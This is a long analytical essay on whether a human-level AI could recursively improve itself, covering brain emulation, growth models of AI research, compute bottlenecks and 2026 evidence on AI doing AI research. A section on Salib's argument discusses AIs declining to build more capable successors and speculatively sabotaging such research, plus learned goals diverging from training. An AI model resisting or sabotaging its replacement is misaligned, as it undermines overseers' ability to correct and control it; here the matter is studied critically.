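Nobody has emulated a human brain. Sotala reports an estimate that doing so in real time would take between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ operations a second, a range so wide that it is hard to say much about the cost. But the thought experiment works whether or not anyone ever builds one:

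| | The researcher | Her emulation | An AI made by machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can save, restore and copy the whole mind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can test a change on an identical copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can run faster on better hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can exchange memories directly with others | No | Not at first | Probably, with its own copies |
| Understands its own mechanism in detail | No | No | No |
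| Has a training program that someone can improve and run again | No | No | Yes |

The emulation immediately gains the first three abilities but not the fourth, because swapping memories requires a standard format for storing them, which Bostrom says the first emulations wouldn't have.

The last row gives Chalmers's reason for denying that emulation on its own is an extendible method. The emulation's intelligence came from evolution and an upbringing, neither of which is a program that engineers can improve and run again. Engineers could improve the scan, but that would only make the copy more faithful to the original brain.

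But Chalmers gives three reasons why emulations might still speed up the path to AI that surpasses everyone. Emulated researchers could work on fast hardware or in large clusters, and so might find an extendible method much sooner than we would. People might be able to modify the emulations to make them more intelligent. And experiments on emulated brains could teach us how thinking works, which would help us design other kinds of AI.

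In the first case, the emulation is in much the same position as the 1,000 copies above and doesn't have to modify its own mind. In the second case, Sotala suggests that it could modify itself by imitating the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering. Bostrom's example is adding neurons to one area of the cortex, or making the neurons there more excitable, and seeing what happens. By Algernon's law, many of these experiments would probably fail, but some limits on biological brains don't apply to an emulation, which needs no food and doesn't have to fit through a birth canal.

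The thought experiment supports part of the parity objection. The emulation is a human mind, so if it can make itself smarter, human intelligence is enough for the task and people have lacked only the means. The thought experiment also suggests that people could get the means by becoming software themselves. If they don't, Chalmers expects enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because a brain with a biological core will keep some of that core's limits on speed and design.

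### Is code really easier to change than a brain?

Most programs are far simpler than the people who edit them, which may be part of why software looks so much easier to edit than a brain. Rearranging electric charges in a computer's memory isn't obviously easier than rearranging matter in a brain, but programmers have built layers of language that let them write "sort this list" without thinking about the charges. Perhaps they could build those layers only because programs are so simple compared with human minds. A human-level AI editing itself would be working on something as complicated as itself, just as we are when we study the brain.

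This objection is a strong one against the idea that an AI could read its own code and spot the mistakes, because trained networks are opaque. Their builders understand the training process much better, but that doesn't tell them much about how to modify a trained network directly. Sotala accepts that nearly all the advantages he lists, apart from hardware and copying, depend on minds being easy enough to modify. He adds that if we can't understand how intelligence works, an AI could still improve itself, though more slowly, by systematically searching similar designs.

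However, editing is only one of the differences. Even an AI that understands nothing about its own workings can save a backup, run a thousand copies of itself and compare their scores. It is also easier to change how a network is trained than to edit the trained network. A researcher can adjust how fast the network learns or what data it sees, then train it again and measure the result.

A company can also keep an AI from reading or changing the numbers that make it up, and has good reason to, since anyone who obtained those numbers could run the AI. So an AI may need its owner's permission to edit itself.

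A more practical limit on copying is that every copy needs chips to run on. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon* guesses that a laboratory spends about 60% of its computing power on customers, 30% on training the next model and 10% on experiments. Copies of an AI researcher would compete with the experiments for that last 10%. The article concludes that it makes sense to run no copies if experiments limit the pace of research and the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher.

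That is a serious problem for the example of 10,000 researcher-years, since our AI has no better ideas than its human equal. But the conclusion is too strong. Copies could still be worth the chips they run on if they made experiments cheaper, caught mistakes before a long run or wrote code that people would otherwise have to write. Laboratories do use computing power this way. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI-agent effort for every human workday, although people still set the priorities and judged the results.

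### Whether the differences break the symmetry

Most of the remaining advantages let an AI do what people could do anyway, but sooner or more cheaply. A government that wanted 10,000 researcher-years of AI research could hire 10,000 researchers for a year. If the work needed a thousand years of sequential thought, 25 generations of scientists with 40-year careers could do it, provided each generation understood the notes of the last. Hall compares a mind that improves itself to a growing reptile, which eats in nibbles when small and in gulps when large, but could have eaten all the same food while small, given enough time.

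Other differences would remain even if people had unlimited time. An experimenter can't get 140 identical people, a surgeon can't restore a brain after a failed operation, and no one can think with a brain the size of a warehouse. All three would be possible with emulated people.

The symmetry between human and artificial minds largely holds for intelligence, but it doesn't imply that a human-equivalent AI will stall where people have. The AI can modify itself from the beginning in ways that people couldn't without technology that doesn't exist yet.

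A difference in speed can also lead to a difference in intelligence, as Bostrom expects. If 1,000 fast copies find a better learning algorithm, their successor may be smarter than the researcher, even though none of the copies was. How far ahead it gets before people can catch up depends partly on how much experiments and limited computing power slow the work.

### An AI might not want to change

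Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor might have different goals and get in their way. People have the same reason to fear a more capable AI. He uses words like "fear" metaphorically, so the argument requires only that an AI acts as if it had goals.

An AI could copy its objective function, the formula its builders used to score its behaviour in training, exactly and still fail to give its successor the same goals. This is because what a system learns to pursue can differ from what the formula rewards. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including those it had no use for, apparently because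 it had learned to value keys for themselves.

Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has learned to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same scoring formula, and the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient than bending them. The successor gets a higher score, but the first AI would consider this a disaster. To prevent it, the first AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of numbers, which is the same problem people face in trying to align AI.

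Salib thinks that if AIs had their way, progress would pause at about human level for this reason, rather than because they lacked the ability to continue. The average person can understand why a more capable AI with different goals would be dangerous, so a human-level AI should too. But few people can improve the most advanced AI, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that a much more capable AI shares its maker's goals. He therefore expects AIs to recognise the danger before they can avoid it.

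An AI would find it harder to refuse safer kinds of self-improvement. Readers of a shorter version of Salib's paper suggested that an AI could buy better processors, attach a search engine to its mind, or make copies that it deleted after each task. It could also keep backups and reverse any change that altered its goals. Salib replied that the safe changes are less likely to transform an AI's abilities, and that a successor whose goals had changed wouldn't want to undo the change. He also thinks that copying can be risky. If an AI's goal is to maximise the amount of metal that it personally bends, a copy would be a rival because it would want to do the bending itself.

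His reply about backups works when an AI modifies itself with nobody watching, but not if the original keeps running and controls whether the new version runs. His reply about safe changes also seems too quick, because making the 1,000 fast copies is a fairly safe change, and the copies might do enough research to solve the problem of preserving goals.

People have the same reason to hesitate. Someone might refuse an operation that would double her intelligence if it could also leave her indifferent to her children. So Salib's argument doesn't favour either side of the parity dispute, though it applies more weakly to AI in one respect, because an AI may not get to choose. Parents and doctors can't easily force enhancement on an unwilling adult, but a company can train a more capable successor whatever the current model prefers. Salib accepts that people could push AI beyond human level against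 the AIs' wishes, though he speculates that the AIs might sabotage the research. Reluctance would also have to be nearly universal to prevent self-improvement, because if 99 AIs out of 100 refused to build a successor, the remaining one could still build it.

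## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

An AI that gets past human level may not get far past it. Getting slightly past takes only one successful step. Suppose an AI and the best human researcher both score 100 at AI research. If the AI and its makers build a successor that scores 101, the successor is better at AI research than any human, even if nobody ever builds one that scores 102. Superintelligence requires a long run of such steps, so reaching it depends heavily on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder.

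### Gains that shrink

In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. If we measure every gain against the starting level, the total is

$$10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 20.$$

The AI's score approaches 120 but never reaches it. (If each percentage applies to the latest machine instead, the limit is about 121.) After only four rounds, the score is already 118.75. This would rule out superintelligence but wouldn't support the parity objection, because the AI levels off near 120 while its makers are still at 100.

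Growth can also be unlimited even though every gain is smaller than the last, as Ord shows using sums of this kind. If the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the AI will eventually pass any level, but very slowly. It would need 12,367 rounds to get from 100 to 200. This series and the previous one both begin with gains of 10 and 5, so after two rounds nobody could tell which one the AI was following.

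Drew McDermott doubted that any method can be extended without limit. He also objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that gains that shrink exponentially add up to a finite total. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the gains can't shrink toward zero. That answers the formal point, but McDermott can accept the definition and still deny that such generations will keep appearing. Chalmers agrees that the premise that they will is open to question.

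Chalmers also argues that speed and numbers could make up for a limit on the quality of thought. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even if it reasoned no better than they did, he thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. The example is odd because most of the project's money went on factories and fissile material, and a mind that did all the physics in a second would still have had to wait years for the plutonium.

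### A model of research that feeds on itself

Researchers who want numerical estimates usually narrow the question to whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI could do all of the research on AI software and nobody added any chips. This model fits a human-equivalent AI well because it starts with an AI that can replace its makers at work.

Let $S$ be the level of the software, measured by how much research the AI can do on a fixed set of chips, and let $R$ be all the research that anyone has done so far. Set both to 1 at the start. The model assumes that

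$$S = R^r,$$

where $r$ is the return to research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains $r$ in terms of doublings. If the total amount of research doubles, the software becomes $2^r$ times as efficient, which is twice as efficient when $r = 1$ and four times when $r = 2$.

The AI does research at a rate proportional to $S$, so

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kS = kR^r.$$

To double $S$, total research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. The next doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the last one did, but the AI now works twice as fast. So each doubling takes

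$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r} - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. This is more than 1 if $r$ is below 1, exactly 1 if $r = 1$, and less than 1 if $r$ is above 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go like this:

| $r$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time until software is 1,024 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 4.8 years | 25 years |
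| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Solving the equation for any $r$ other than 1 gives

$$R(t) = \bigl[1 - (r-1)kt\bigr]^{-\frac{1}{r-1}}.$$

When $r$ is above 1, the bracket reaches zero at $t = 1/((r-1)k)$, and the software's efficiency becomes infinite at that time. In the table this happens after 3.4 years for $r = 2$ and 9.2 years for $r = 1.2$. When $r$ is below 1, the bracket never reaches zero, and efficiency grows as a power of time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

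With $r = 0.8$, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in 25 years and never stops improving, so it is misleading to describe progress with $r$ below 1 as "fizzling out", as people often do. Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% is a far more pessimistic assumption, because it has a ceiling. A low $r$ is therefore evidence against an explosion, but not evidence that a human-equivalent AI would stay at our level.

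In the model, a thousandfold rise in $S$ could mean only that the same chips run a thousand times as many copies of the AI, none of them smarter than the first. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since the copies could also spend some of their time making their successors more intelligent.

### Good ideas get harder to find

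The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion needs growth assumptions that nobody has properly supported. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as we are.

Thorstad's most important reason for doubting that each improvement makes the next one easier is that research gets harder as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each researcher was contributing only about an eighteenth as much to that progress as in 1971. Thorstad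 says replacing the researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

This is a good argument, but the model above already allows for it. If ideas become harder to find, $r$ is lower. The chip industry kept up its pace by hiring many more researchers, and in the model the AI's own progress supplies the extra research. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty, which we can't infer from rising difficulty alone. Thorstad also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond what we know, so his argument is compatible with an AI that becomes smarter than its makers.

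Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He nevertheless expects a 10% gain in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

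Thorstad is right about the example, because one early success is very weak evidence about the fortieth generation of machines. But Chalmers's fallback is that a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together produce some of the same effects.

Yudkowsky sets out what severe diminishing returns would look like. Suppose that an AI does $w$ units of work on improving itself, and that its performance rises only with the logarithm of $w$. With 1,000 units of work, it gains $\ln 1000 \approx 6.908$. If it puts that gain back into the work, the result is

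$$\ln(1000 + 6.908) \approx 6.915,$$

which is better by a tenth of one percent. A third round adds almost nothing. In this world someone could build an artificial von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve only a little more than one, and it might be cheaper to employ people.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect improvements to become exponentially harder, partly because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this comparison is a great simplification. It also concerns how fast natural selection improved brains, not how fast researchers would improve software. Still, it's some evidence that better minds don't become exponentially harder to make as soon as they approach our level. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

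Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence were proportional to transistors, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which few people believe.

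The transistor example works well against anyone who equates hardware with intelligence. The chess example is weaker, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Each 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a fixed opponent by ten, so if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly but its odds rise exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed scale either, so gains may be "proportionate" on one reasonable scale and not on another.

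Thorstad's best historical warning about extrapolation is a well-known 1960 model of population growth. The model fitted past data well but implied that the number of people, now a little over eight billion, would become infinite by 2026.

### Waiting for experiments and chips

AI research requires experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips, which in turn need factories and power stations. Software improvements can speed up further research much sooner than hardware improvements can. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains, developers can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to manufacture and install.

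Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to Fermi's nuclear reactor, where the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that came out late to keep growing. He says that with the same multiplication factor but no need for the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. An AI that can improve itself using only the chips it already has is like this faster reaction. If it needs a new chip factory for each round of improvement, it may still improve without limit, but people will have years to react.

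Even the software loop includes some waiting. Suppose that a research project takes ten months, of which the researchers spend seven thinking and writing code and three waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 months. If AI does them instantly, it still takes three. By Amdahl's law, the most that the whole project can speed up is

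$$\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3.3 \text{ times}.$$

Thorstad gives the same argument with other numbers, in which nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the limit is ten times.

A limit like this can turn an explosion into something much tamer. Take the case of $r = 2$ from the table, where software becomes 1,024 times as efficient in 3.3 years. Now suppose that 30% of the original time for each unit of research is waiting that never gets any shorter. The time needed is then

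$$\frac{1}{k}\int_1^{32} \left(0.3 + \frac{0.7}{R^2}\right) dR \approx 34 \text{ years},$$

with $k \approx 0.293$ per year, the value at which the first doubling would take a year without the waiting. The date on which efficiency becomes infinite disappears altogether. So a high $r$ doesn't guarantee an explosion if part of the work refuses to speed up.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that the waiting never shrinks. If researchers learn to get the same information from smaller or fewer experiments, the waiting shrinks too. If it fell from 30% of the original time to 3%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 3.3 to 33. More chips would also let researchers run more experiments at the same time. Even a permanent limit of 3.3 would restrict only the pace of research. AI could still surpass people, though we would have more time to notice.

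Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is zero when the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, if nobody works in shifts, a taxi company with twenty drivers and ten taxis gains nothing from a twenty-first driver. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ for research labour and computing power at AI companies. In their main model, the two inputs are strong substitutes, so clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, $\sigma$ is close to zero and an intelligence explosion would need proportionately more chips.

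So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress requires experiments on the scale of the largest models. There is some reason to think it does. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An AI with better judgement might guess which ideas would fail at large scale, but a human-equivalent AI would presumably guess about as well as Paino's colleagues.

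### Estimates of the returns

To estimate $r$ from history, we can divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of total research. Suppose that research doubles every year. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, then

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 2} \approx 1.6,$$

and if it becomes ten times as efficient, $r$ is about 3.3. The trouble is that nobody knows either growth rate very well.

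*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, but the ranges are wide and fall on both sides of 1. The underlying data are poor, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that detailed records of software progress over time are rare. Computer chess is one of the few fields where researchers could attempt an estimate.

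Two corrections to these figures have opposite effects. Published estimates of $r$ have assumed that software efficiency grows threefold each year. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this too conservative and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. By the formula above, moving from three to ten would roughly double $r$.

The other correction concerns where the efficiency came from. Researchers compared the modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. In a small training run, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power to match the older network. In a run thirty times as large, it needed 26 times less. So a single invention keeps producing new "software progress" for years as companies build larger models, even if nobody has another idea. These gains would stop if the number of chips stopped growing, so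 past estimates probably overstate how much of the progress came from research. The experiments were tiny by industry standards, though, and some progress comes from better training data, which may depend less on scale.

The Epoch AI newsletter tentatively concludes that the shortage of computing power would probably prevent a software explosion, but it gives about a 15% chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient in one year if AI automated the research.

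Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to another of the simple model's assumptions, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per chip on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). Each has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion.

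More efficiency without more capability leaves people as the bottleneck. If they still have to do a share $h$ of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply their output by at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ now measures how well one research task can replace another. With $\sigma = 0$ and $h = 0.3$, this is the 3.3 of Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, it is about 22, because researchers can partly work around the slow tasks. More capability without more efficiency also fails, since it spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

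Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that varied every input within its range of uncertainty, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

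*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a five-point gain, like the one between the record scores of October and November 2026, would raise productivity by 54%, but the threshold requires it to double. The paper also finds signs that the 9% is rising.

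These estimates suggest that compounding was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but might become so. Ord shows that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because that depends on returns at levels no one has reached. Rapid improvement may stall after several rounds, and slow improvement may speed up once AI can do the last few tasks that still need people.

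### Human level as a ceiling or a local peak

Returns might also fall to zero when an AI reaches human level, in which case the bootstrap argument would fail. This would happen if human intelligence were the highest possible, or if every small change to a human-level mind made it worse.

The usual reply, which Chalmers borrows from McDermott, is that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. McDermott agreed with this point. Our ancestors presumably started civilisation before they became far more intelligent than it required. If so, we are near the bottom of the range of minds that can do science and build computers.

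A local peak is a more plausible worry than an absolute ceiling. A climber who only ever walks uphill will stop at the top of a small hill, even if there is a mountain nearby. Chalmers thinks that this is unlikely to trap AI, because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways and a local peak requires every one of them to lead down. If there were twenty independent directions, each with an even chance of leading up, the chance that all of them led down would be

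$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \text{one in a million}.$$

Designers who see a promising design far from the present one can also build it directly, whereas evolution would have to produce all the designs in between.

The one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply to the human brain, because evolution has been improving it for a long time and has presumably used up the easy improvements. By Algernon's law, our brains may well be close to a local peak. But an AI made by machine learning has reached the same level by a different route, and there's no reason why its improvements should run out where ours did. An emulated human brain would be more likely to get stuck.

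Learning only by imitating people might still have kept AI at human level, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against this, because an AI that could do no better than the people it learned from would not have been much help with it.

There are surely limits higher up. Ord lists several, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, the information available in the training data, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. An explosion could stop at any of these, well below the limits of intelligence itself. He expects progress to speed up as AI replaces human labour, then settle at a fast but steady rate when the feedback loop can't get shorter, and finally level off.

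### Whether enhanced people would get the same returns

According to the parity objection, if intelligence compounds in machines, it should compound in people too. Chalmers accepts this up to a point. An enhanced person might discover enhancement methods that nobody else could find, and the people who used those methods might discover better ones.

If enhanced people did AI research, they would face the same returns as an AI of equal ability, because the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find and the experiments would take just as long. But an AI that makes AI software twice as efficient can double the AI labour available for the next round, whereas the same result would give enhanced researchers a better tool without improving their own brains.

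For a real loop of their own, they would have to research enhancement. Nobody has a good estimate of $r$ for that, since people have hardly begun. It could even be higher than for AI, if the field still has most of its easy discoveries ahead of it. But selecting or editing embryos involves a wait that intelligence can't do much about. Suppose that each round takes 25 years, made up of five years of research and twenty years for the child to grow up. Infinitely clever researchers could cut this to twenty years, so by Amdahl's law the process can speed up by a factor of at most

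$$\frac{25}{20} = 1.25.$$

If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, people would need 49 generations to become a hundred times as intelligent as they are now, assuming that such a comparison means anything. That would take 1,225 years at the original pace of 25 years per generation, or 980 years at the maximum pace of 20. The gains compound in both cases, but they don't lead to an explosion.

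A method that worked on adults would remove most of this wait. If a treatment took a month and made its inventors 10% better at inventing treatments, the loop would work much like the AI's, at least until it reached the limits of what a biological brain can do.

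## How far AI has come in improving AI

AI companies now use AI in most of their research, and people often call this self-improvement. The word covers three rather different achievements:

- Assisted improvement: people use an AI to build better AI.
- Unattended improvement: an AI builds better AI while nobody directs the work.
- Recursive self-improvement: an AI improves itself or builds a successor, and the new version is also better at making the next improvement.

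Assisted improvement is easy to establish, because even an AI that only tidied up its makers' code would count. A system can count as unattended even if someone chooses its goal and switches it on, as long as no one steps in before it finishes. To establish recursive self-improvement, we have to give the old and new versions the same AI to improve and the same budget, then see which improves it more. A series of rising scores isn't enough, since a mechanic can make a car faster every day for a week without becoming a better mechanic.

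Gains in AI can compound while people still do part of the work. If better AI makes a laboratory better at building AI, the laboratory as a whole is improving recursively, even if its human members get no smarter.

### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed evidence of assisted improvement comes from Anthropic, which also sells the AI in question. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If anything, the 80% understates Claude's share, because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines.

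The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without any AI. The company suspects this estimate is also too high, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

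One researcher at METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding. A standard economic model then gives an increase in their total output of

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8 \text{ times}.$$

This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful. When code takes little effort to produce, people use it for things they wouldn't have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but presumably nobody would have spent four years on them.

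Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers have to check Claude's code line by line because it too often invents something that doesn't work. Anthropic thinks Claude's code is now about as good as its human engineers' code, but agrees that human review has become a bottleneck.

Code is only part of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to cover the rest. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated the AI's role on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work.

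By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

It is an obvious weakness that Claude rated its own contribution. A generous rater would presumably have been generous about February too, though, so the increase is harder to explain away than the level. The 26% also limits how much difference the tasks that Claude leads can make. If the shares represent working time, then even if Claude did its 26% instantly, Amdahl's law would let the research go only

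$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35 \text{ times}$$

as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

OpenAI had aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. "Intern" seems a fair description of the agents its researchers were using by August, which did a lot of the work while people set the priorities.

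### What AI can do when people set the goal

AI does much better on its own when someone has already decided what to aim for and how to measure it. METR usually measures this by the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027. They would still fail half of the month-long tasks, and many of a researcher's tasks in a month have no checkable answer.

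Anthropic runs a more specific test on each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

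We shouldn't conclude that Claude can train real models 52 times as fast, because Anthropic points out that the factor depends heavily on how wasteful the original code was, and people have already optimised the code for its largest models. Nor do we know what the skilled person could achieve in a month. But every model took the same test, so the improvement from 3 to 52 in under a year is real.

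Anthropic has also let a group of Claude agents loose on an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score has a natural floor, how well the weak model does by itself, and a natural ceiling, how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method recovered:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

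For example, if the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a score of 70 would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because two people working a 40-hour week put in 80 hours and the agents had ten times as long. But the agents cost only about $22 an hour, and nobody had to design experiments for them, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The more serious reservation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where it would have been useful.

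In both experiments, AI made improvements unattended, within limits that people set. To go beyond those limits, an AI would need the judgement to decide what is worth trying. Anthropic tested a small part of this judgement. It found 129 moments in the records of real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

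These were moments at which the researcher had made a mistake, so they were easy to beat. On 127 other moments, at which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. We can combine the two figures to get a rough idea of who has the better judgement overall. If a fraction $p$ of a researcher's decisions are mistakes, the model wins half of all comparisons when

$$0.64p + 0.20(1 - p) = 0.5,$$

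which gives $p \approx 0.68$. So Mythos Preview would have matched the researchers only if about two-thirds of their decisions were mistakes. That seems unlikely, and the true threshold may be higher, because a Claude judge may prefer Claude's suggestions. It is still notable that the figure rose by 13 percentage points in five months.

Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than people think, because great ideas in AI arrive years apart and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This account fits the history of many small gains in efficiency. But someone has to notice what is broken, and Epoch AI's tests of models on its own office tasks suggest that they are still poor at telling which results are important.

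### Rewriting the learning algorithm

Improving the learning algorithm would help an AI make its successors more intelligent, rather than just faster or cheaper. Every later training run would benefit, including the one that produces the next AI to do this research. In August 2026, Chi, Li and colleagues published *AI4AI-Bench*, a test of how well AI does this kind of work, and they argue that most of any compounding improvement would have to come from such work.

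The test uses ten real research projects, each with its own way of training or adjusting a model. One trains an image generator to make more attractive pictures, and another makes a language model forget something. An AI agent gets four hours and one graphics chip to improve the algorithm. The researchers then run its code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the result on a measure the agent couldn't use while working. A score of 0 means the resulting model is useless, 0.1 means it is as good as the one from the original algorithm, and 1 means it is perfect.

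Chi and his colleagues ran 290 attempts with six AI models at various levels of reasoning effort. The average score was 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which closed about 17% of the gap between the original algorithm's score and a perfect one. In 124 attempts, the agent made the project worse.

More than half of the submissions that the researchers could classify (141 of 263) didn't really attempt the task, because they changed only the conditions of training, such as its length or the size of each step. The other 122 changed how the model learned, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. The share that made this kind of change rose from 8% at the lowest level of reasoning effort to 64% at the highest. Stronger agents also made such changes more often, so the higher scores are partly due to their ability rather than to the changes themselves.

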